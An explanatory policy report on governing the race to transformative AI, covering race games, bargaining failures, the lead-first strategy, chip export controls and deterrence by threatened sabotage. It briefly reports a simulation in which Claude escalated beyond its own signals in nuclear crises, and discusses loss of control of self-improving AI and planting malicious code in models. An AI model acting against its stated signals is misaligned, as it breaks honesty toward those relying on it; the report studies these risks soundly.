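# Governing transformative AI to prevent conflict and coordination failures among developers and states

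## How rational actors with powerful AI can end up in conflict

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments, above all those of the United States and China, increasingly treat it as a source of national power. These actors compete for money, security and influence, but they share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes of that competition, such as a war or a race in which everyone skimps on safety to move faster. One branch of AI governance studies the institutions that could let rivals act on that shared interest when each has some reason not to.

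Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, an early overview of the field, counted great-power war among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. First-strike advantages, shifts in power or new means of destruction could each give a state a reason to attack early. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, then set out a research programme devoted to cooperation failure, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with the worst outcomes that AI might bring. A cooperation failure is an outcome, such as a war, an executed threat or a reckless race, that leaves every party worse off than an available agreement would. Executed threats are included because carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too.

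Clifton argues that AI could make the old problem of failed bargaining worse, partly because the losses may grow with the power of the bargainers. AI systems may also differ from people in how firmly they can commit themselves, whether they can rewrite themselves or build successors, and how well they can predict one another, though some of these differences could help prevent conflict.

The actors are companies, states and the AI systems that act for them. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable models. States regulate these developers, buy from them and may one day direct them. It can be hard to tell where a developer ends and a state begins, and a rival may think the two are more closely tied than they are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Chinese military researchers who saw the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program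 from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

### Three games

Much of the theory starts from games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Clifton defines the game as a social dilemma if R is larger than both P and S, 2R is larger than T + S, and at least one of two temptations to defect, greed or fear, is positive. Greed, T − R, is the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear, P − S, is the extra loss from being the only one to cooperate. Both players gain if both cooperate, but their individual incentives can lead them to defect.

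The kind of institution that would help depends on which temptation is present. The payoffs in the three tables are Clifton's, and each cell lists A's payoff first. The AI stories are illustrations.

Take two frontier developers, each deciding whether to test a new model thoroughly or to rush it out.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A rushes | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

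A scores one point more by rushing than by testing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both rush and end at −2, though each would have ended at −1 if both had tested. Without enforcement, talking does not help, because each would break its promise even if certain that the other would keep its own. A penalty of more than one point for rushing would make testing the better choice whatever the other does, provided somebody can detect the rushing and enforce the penalty.

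The prisoner's dilemma took shape in the 1950s at the American research organisation RAND, according to its report *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and RAND researchers now apply it to AI. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China as players in a single-round game. Mutual cooperation gave the highest economic growth, yet in equilibrium each side sabotaged the other. The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the game to a nuclear arms race, where building weapons costs 1 and lets the builder take 2 from an unarmed rival, but denies that the AI race has the same structure. Whether it does depends largely on how dangerous the players think the technology is.

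Suppose both governments believe that whoever rushes to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks, will probably lose control of it. Each would then prefer a joint halt to winning the race.

| Stag Hunt | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed no longer gives a player a reason to build, because building while the rival halts brings 2 and halting too brings 3. Fear can still lead a player to build, because halting is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more likely than not to halt. Two players who would both prefer that both halt can therefore end up building only because each suspects the other will. There is some reason to hope the real situation is like this. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and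 International Security* (2025) that Washington and Beijing would each lose if the other's AI systems escaped human control altogether.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought it far-fetched that two states would get stuck in a Stag Hunt, because they could simply talk. The payoffs give some reason to doubt that talking would be enough. Even if A secretly plans to build, it gains from B's halting (2 instead of 1), so A would promise to halt either way, and B learns little from the promise. B needs assurance, meaning evidence of what A is actually doing, but it does not need anyone to enforce an agreement.

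Now let two states each order the other to stop a large training run.

| Chicken | B yields | B defies |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A defies | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If both defy, attacks on data centres follow, which is far worse for each side than giving way. Fear is absent, because a player who is sure that the other will defy does best to yield. Greed is present, and it makes assurance backfire, because the surer A is that B will yield, the more attractive defiance becomes. (These numbers put Chicken on the edge of the definition, since 2R and T + S both equal 0.) The game has two stable outcomes in which one side backs down, and the payoffs don't determine which side that will be. In the remaining equilibrium, each side defies with probability one tenth, so both defy one time in a hundred. The players need a way to coordinate on who gives way, such as a rule about taking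 turns or a mediator both will listen to. Without one, each has a reason to bind itself first, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, which leads to a commitment race.

### Why a better deal can still fail

A game with two choices leaves out bargaining, which is most of what diplomats do. If war is so destructive, why don't states agree to the outcome it would have produced and keep what the fighting would have destroyed?

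Fearon argued that because war is costly, some settlement leaves both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability p, and the costs of war are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer any share for A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to fighting. The width of that range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Explaining a war therefore requires identifying what stopped the two sides from reaching a settlement they both preferred, even if they expected to gain from fighting.

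Fearon's proof assumed that the parties can divide the prize and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that neither assumption is essential. The parties can award an indivisible prize through a lottery that gives each side the same chance it would have of winning a war, and both avoid the damage of fighting. The right to build the first superintelligence may look like such a prize. But the loser of the lottery may fight anyway, so the real obstacle is that neither side can bind itself to accept the result.

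Private information can also prevent a settlement when the sides have a reason to lie about it. If each side in the $100 dispute is sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Sharing information may not resolve this, because leaders exaggerate their strength to get better terms or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise, and their rivals know this. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not use that knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

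This sort of mistake seems likely with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. States would also face Japan's difficulty, because demonstrating a way into a rival's networks would show the rival what to repair.

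Letting AI systems handle communication between rivals would not guarantee honesty either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Anthropic's Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it exceeded its signals 70% of the time. An opponent who had learned to trust its early signals would have been badly surprised, although these were simulations with models from early 2026.

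More information does not always bring peace, though. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose leaders became more willing to fight as they became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell instead explains such cases by the commitment problem, in which one side cannot make a promise that others can trust because it will later benefit from breaking it.

### A promise that B cannot keep

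Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now would decide who gets the prize in both periods, and A would win with probability 0.7. If they wait, B will grow stronger and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, whenever it happens.

War now is worth 1.3 to A (0.7 of a total prize of 2, minus the 0.1 A loses by fighting) and 0.5 to B. These add up to 1.8, so peace would save 0.2, and a deal that gave A 1.4 and B 0.6 would leave both better off than war. But the prize is worth only 1 in the first period, so A cannot collect 1.4 at once. It would have to take everything now and rely on B to hand over 0.4 later.

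B will not keep its promise to accept 0.6, because by the second period a war would bring B 0.7 and A only 0.1. If B can then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers A 0.1. In that case, peace is worth at most 1.1 to A.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Peace, with B setting the terms later | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| The split that both prefer to war | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

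So A attacks, knowing that both could have done better. Assumptions about the later bargaining that are more generous to A barely help. B can get 0.7 by fighting later, so the most it could credibly leave A is 0.3, which is only what A expects from attacking now. If A's later chance of winning were 0.15 instead of 0.2, that maximum would fall to 0.25, and A would attack however the two bargained later.

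Powell's general rule is that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Let M be what a side can secure by fighting, V the value of the whole prize over time, and δ the weight that the parties give to the next period. With B as the rising side, the condition is

δM<sub>B</sub>(next) − M<sub>B</sub>(now) > V − [M<sub>A</sub>(now) + M<sub>B</sub>(now)].

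In the example, δ is 1. What B can secure by fighting rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, and the surplus is also 0.2. This puts the example exactly at the threshold for war, so the terms of the later bargaining are enough to cause war.

In this scenario, neither side lies or wants conquest, and each understands the other perfectly. A may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack because, as Fearon stresses, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong.

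Powell found the same mechanism behind surprise attacks. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. By Powell's formula, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both sides are patient, no settlement would hold once striking first adds more than 25 percentage points to the chance of victory. A cyberweapon could give such an advantage if it works only until the victim notices it.

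### When one state nears a decisive AI lead

With powerful AI, the rising side, B, could be a state close to a decisive AI lead, and A could be a rival that is still formidable. Patell and Guest consider the case where the United States is the rising side. Some writers expect that sole possession of powerful AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way through every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. This may not matter much for the risk of war, since a rival that believes in the threat has the same reason to act early.

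Washington could sincerely promise restraint, but its conduct under today's ordinary constraints is weak evidence of how it would act with hardly any. Officials and their aims also change. Meanwhile, frontier developers are telling everybody that the stakes are high. For example, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations.

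The shift in power may be smaller than the two-period example assumes. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. While those forces survive, war costs far more than the example's 0.1. If war costs each side more than 0.4 in the example, A stays at peace even if B takes the whole prize in the second period.

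The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that a war now decides both periods. Bombing data centres might only delay the rival. If the war settled only the first period and power shifted anyway, A would get 0.6 from fighting and 0.1 afterwards, a total of 0.7, much less than the 1.1 available in peace. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the whole account, arguing that it does not specify how costly fighting resolves the commitment problem.

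By contrast, Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think leaders might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They suggest that preventive war is less likely for now because many policymakers probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, though that skepticism is an uncomfortable thing to depend on. Patell and Guest point out that expert estimates of the danger vary enormously, with Dan Hendrycks and co-authors near the top of the range and Zachary Burdette and colleagues near the bottom.

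*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, an institution can be useful just by making war less likely. Clifton grants that a unipolar world, with a single dominant actor, should see less conflict than a multipolar one, but only once the dominance is complete. Institutions are therefore still needed during the power shift that comes first, even if one side eventually wins.

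### Five jobs for an institution

In each of these failures, rivals lack something that an institution might supply. Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, calls for shared safety and security standards, ways to check compliance, and incentives to take part. The games and the bargaining account suggest a slightly longer list of needs, and one can judge any proposal by how many of them it meets and how well.

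1. Share information. Rivals who know each other's strength and intentions are less likely to both expect victory. They need some reason to tell the truth, and some protection for secrets that lose their value once known.
2. Verify, which means giving the parties the means to check that others are keeping an agreement. In a Stag Hunt this may be enough by itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma no penalty works without it.
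3. Make commitments credible, through penalties, outside guarantors or arrangements that put a breach out of reach. This is what would let B pay the 0.4 that it owes.
4. Divide the gains. Every party has to get more from the deal than it could get by fighting or racing, and where the prize will not split neatly, somebody has to arrange side payments, shared ownership or turns.
5. Manage crises. When two sides are already on a collision course, they need a direct line and some settled idea of who does what. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can make sense of events, and existing hotlines may be too slow for that unless governments prepare in advance.

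## Taking the lead first and setting the rules afterwards

One way to get these jobs done is to let a single state or alliance get so far ahead that it can do most of them itself. It could slow down for safety without losing its lead, reward those who accept its rules and punish those who don't. Rivals with no hope of catching up would have less to gain from skimping on safety. The usual candidate is the United States, together with its democratic allies.

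Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for this strategy in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a similar strategy that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that Amodei and RAND call the strategy an "entente", while some supporters privately prefer "crush China". Tegmark thinks that, whatever one's politics, the strategy would harm American security.

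### What a long lead could buy

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If superintelligent systems compressed a century of weapons research into less than ten years, a lead of one to three years could create a similar gap. Aschenbrenner expects that the leader could even disable a rival's nuclear forces, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers, but Fearon disputes this.

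A lead also gives the leader time to investigate problems. Suppose its newest systems start behaving in ways that its engineers can't explain, and it wants to pause for six months to find out why. If it has a two-year lead, it will still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but if its lead is only two months, it will end up four months behind, so it probably won't pause at all.

Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would collapse. Cold War arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a state that secretly built a few more gained little. But if a few months' advantage in AI is decisive, a state could win outright with a secret crash programme, and each side would suspect the other of running one. He thinks the deal should come later, once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share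 the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

Amodei puts more weight on building a large coalition. It would use "robust military superiority" as the stick and a share of AI's benefits as the carrot, offering that share to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy (quoted in North, 2025). His model is Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. North doubts that the programme achieved much, since the nuclear stand-off continued.

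Aschenbrenner draws on the same nuclear history, but it is an awkward precedent because two rivals set the rules together, long after the United States had lost its early lead. The American monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968 with Soviet backing.

### Chips, secrets and allies

A leader can widen the gap by speeding up or by holding its rivals back. Holding them back is easier to reconcile with safety, because it doesn't require the leader to hurry.

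Export controls on chips are the main tool. They can work because a few places dominate the supply chain. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chain where one region has over 65% of the world market. The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of advanced AI chips in 2022, and it tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025 it also capped sales to most other countries, though it later withdrew the caps.

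Such controls make computing more expensive for the rival, but they may not stop the rival from getting it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent chip from Nvidia, the dominant American designer. But chips make up only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre, and manufacturing accounts for a small part of Nvidia's price. Aschenbrenner concluded that China could absorb the extra cost, although how many chips it could make was an open question.

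Electricity and construction could matter as much. According to Aschenbrenner, China added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. It concluded that no democracy, including the United States, could build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

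Washington has not applied its chip controls consistently. In 2025 it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency*. It has since allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 there for a 25% fee, while asking its partners to coordinate their own controls. CEPA's *Pax Silica* quotes policy analyst Pablo Chavez on the result: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing. Anyone who believes that a lead in AI decides everything should be alarmed that the government is giving up part of that lead for a 25% fee, although one can argue that the sales keep China dependent on American suppliers.

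Controls also achieve little if the rival can steal the results. Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of algorithms and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. American companies' advantage in algorithms might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, yet an insider could explain the essentials in an hour's call. If China stole the weights of a system that could do AI research by itself, it could start its own intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

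*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. It puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 and considers it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would get them to level 4. Even perfect security at the laboratory would not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a publicly available one.

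Tighter security also has drawbacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that isolated networks and intense surveillance could deter talented researchers, and that gathering the work in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. It also notes that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy.

The remaining tool is to give allies a reason to keep cooperating. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chain for chips and AI, from critical minerals to data centres. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* lists the first six partners as Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* traces the approach back through the Biden administration's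 mineral and semiconductor partnerships to a digital programme of 2018, so it has continued under different presidents. However, CEPA noted that Canada and the European Union were missing, and that neither Singapore nor Israel controls a significant chokepoint. Securing supplies is also a narrower aim than Amodei's, which was to offer the benefits of AI in exchange for political support.

### The lead without the rules

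American policy has embraced the goal of winning the AI race, but plans for the winner to then set up international rules are harder to find. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory by the United States and its allies imperative.

On 1 September 2026 a White House official said that the United States would ask the G20 to create no new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) reported the request in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, when a two-day meeting opened in North Carolina, the first in a series leading up to the leaders' summit in Miami in December. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan notes that governments cite its language when they regulate at home. The United States had taken a similar position at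 the Paris AI summit in 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation and the United States refused to sign the international statement.

A supporter of the lead-first strategy could argue that institutions created now would give rivals a say while the lead is still small, and might slow the leader more than anyone else. On this view, it would be better to build them after the race is won.

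But that defence works only if the winner still wants safety rules. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would act as its makers intend. A leader that cares little about alignment is unlikely to spend a longer lead working on it.

### How much lead is enough?

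Aschenbrenner thinks the leader needs to be about two years ahead, both for safety and for military dominance, though in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of months might be militarily decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the lead would have to be large in capability as well as in time. If AI advances through many small steps, being one step ahead may not bring dominance, and the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Robots and weapons would also still have to be manufactured, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe which suggests that armies are slow to turn general-purpose technologies into military strength.

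The American lead over China looks much larger in money than in what the models can do. Brookings reports an estimate of about $286 billion in private American AI investment in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that a Chinese model, Yi-Large, had reached the class of OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest public American ones. This comparison leaves out unreleased models, but the visible lead is well short of two years.

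A lead in AI may be hard to extend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. AI that discovers better algorithms for training its successors could change this, but only if those discoveries don't soon bring diminishing returns too.

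### What could go wrong on the way

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven challenges for an American national project. The project would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn better AI into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, all seven would succeed about one time in five. In practice the challenges are linked, since a long lead would help with several, but the project would still have to meet all of them quickly. The institute favours a global halt, so its pessimism is to be expected. It does rate the risk of misuse under such a project as low, because few people would have access to the technology.

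War is the danger that Aschenbrenner's own argument makes most obvious. There would be a short period before the leader had turned its AI into working defences, and a rival could still try to knock out its data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring dominance should expect an attack. They consider three ways in which the leader might avoid one:

- The rival might not understand what is at stake. But then it isn't racing to superintelligence, and the leader has no need to race either.
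- The leader might hide its progress. But a project of that size would show up in electricity use, supply chains and the activities of researchers.
- The rival might hold back because it expects to win. But then the race is close, and nobody has a lead to spend on safety.

Good security can make an attack more likely, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to bomb it.

Aschenbrenner hopes that the offer of a deal would prevent this, but Washington would make the offer only when its victory was clear. China, like state A in the two-period example, would then have to choose between trusting the promise and fighting while it still could. Fear of nuclear retaliation might restrain it, although Katzke and Futerman think a state might gamble that a limited strike would not escalate. An earlier offer, with guarantees that would survive the shift in power, would be safer,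 but it would closely resemble the treaty that Aschenbrenner dismisses as fanciful.

A leader might also use its lead to go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of progress, each generation of AI lasts half as long before the next replaces it. Researchers then have half the time to study it or use it for safety work. A leader that is two years ahead can slow down to restore some of that time, but nothing obliges it to. And a rival that expects the leader to pause has a reason to keep racing, because it could catch up during the pause.

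They use a simple game to show how these doubts change the incentives. In the version that favours racing, a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint brings each side 3, mutual racing brings each 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. Racing against a rival that holds back then gains nothing over holding back too. But if there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is still the better choice, because against a racer it brings 1 and holding back brings 0. They reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that cooperation has further benefits, which these payoffs do not include. That reply has some force if, as they believe, China is not yet racing.

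The leader could also win and then lose control of the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one state dominance, since slower progress would let others keep up or intervene. But control is also most likely to fail when AI improves fast, because safety methods that worked on one generation may not work on the next, and there is little time to invent new ones.

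Supporters of the strategy acknowledge this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei denies that AI systems will inevitably seek power but accepts that misalignment is a real risk. He also wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models and might be only one or two years away from building them by itself.

A government could decide that the risk is worth taking. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if they don't. If these leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, they will build it. If the percentages were reversed, they should hold back, but nobody knows either number with much confidence.

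Even a leading state that keeps control of its AI might not stay a democracy. The company, official or agency in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitutional tradition would prevent such abuses, but a race favours speed and secrecy, which would leave Congress, the courts and voters little chance to intervene before the system was ready.

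## Deterring a dash for superintelligence with the threat of sabotage

A rival that fears permanent defeat may attack before the leader's AI is ready. Supporters of the lead-first strategy see this as a danger to get through quickly, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to deter both sides from rushing to build superintelligence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

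Suppose the United States starts a project that could give it superintelligence well before China. If the United States loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including China. If it keeps control, China faces a rival that may be able to dominate it completely. Either way, China has a reason to disable the project. The United States can foresee this, and the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, so neither country makes the attempt.

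Sabotage can range from covert interference with a model's training, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that threats of sabotage will slow the leading state whether or not anyone plans it. Delaney puts the chance of this at about 25%, assuming the United States leads. That figure combines a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington will then back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show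 that MAIM can fail at several points. The recommendation is that governments should make this kind of deterrence more stable, because the likely alternatives are worse.

### Deterrence without trust

MAIM can start without a treaty and without either side believing the other's promises. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. AI projects are also vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it would rather spend on the race.

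The saboteur may also care more about the outcome. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail even if its army is weaker. A state that fears for its survival should accept more risk than one that hopes to dominate. Delaney expects that American voters would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about winning a decisive advantage.

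MAIM could also push rivals towards negotiated limits. A wary government won't agree to halt its own project unless it can detect and stop cheating. Sabotage gives it a way to stop cheating, and the threat of sabotage gives the other side a reason to let inspectors in. Delaney argues that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through the next several years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

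### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

This kind of deterrence has four requirements, and all of them are harder to meet for AI than for nuclear weapons.

| Requirement | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A visible threshold | A nuclear attack is a distinct event | AI takes over AI research by degrees |
| Detection in time | A state can retaliate even after the attack | A state must notice the project before it succeeds |
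| A capability that survives countermeasures | Submarines and mobile launchers can survive a first strike | Sabotage must still work after the rival hides, hardens or disperses its project |
| Control of escalation | Fear of retaliation discourages both sides from starting | The saboteur has to strike first and keep the response limited |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, so better protection for each side's weapons made both safer. MAIM, by contrast, works only if each side's AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage.

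Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD differ and think critics make too much of the comparison. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China and the United States, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

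### Where is the line?

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this leaves almost no time to respond. An AI system that can write ordinary software on its own may need little change before it can do AI research. The leader could also automate a bit more each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, which suggests that a state could easily cross the line unnoticed.

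Software makes the problem worse. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, perhaps without new construction or unusual electricity use to alert it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it must be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example shows that a state can be vague about when it would respond, but everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could begin inside a company without outsiders knowing.

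AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the inventors of MAIM acknowledge. Inspections would help, and MAIM's inventors want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand access. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one. The state could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

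MAIM also depends on how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. If it took days, China might notice too late. If it took many years, China could probably keep up and would have no need to attack. MAIM works best between these extremes, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall there, at months to years. Even then, Chinese leaders would have to recognise what was happening. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

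### Would sabotage be enough?

Disrupting a project may only delay it. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can restore the last undamaged version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in war games, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. A few war games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the worry that sabotage would become a routine setback in the race.

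In 2025 Mazarr and RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state could also make its AI work harder to attack by moving it into underground data centres or spreading training across many sites.

Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and must spend 10 on an attempt. If sabotage stops the attempt with probability q, the attempt is worth 100(1 − q) − 10 on average, so sabotage must work at least 90% of the time to deter the government. Rehman and his colleagues noted that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat adds little reason not to try.

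The saboteur could make up for this by threatening further harm. If a failed attempt also brought retaliation that lowered the government's payoff by 90, sabotage would have to work only about 47% of the time. But that retaliation would have to hit targets beyond the AI project, and MIRI warns that such threats are far more likely to lead to war. A government that hates risk might give up sooner than these averages suggest, while one that believes its survival depends on winning might accept very poor odds.

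Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. That state would have to divert resources to protecting its project, and if it also refused to negotiate or allow inspections, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Delaney adds that a saboteur could plant malicious code in a model, or just claim to have done so. The leader might then be afraid to use its own AI for military purposes, which would hurt it much more than a delay would.

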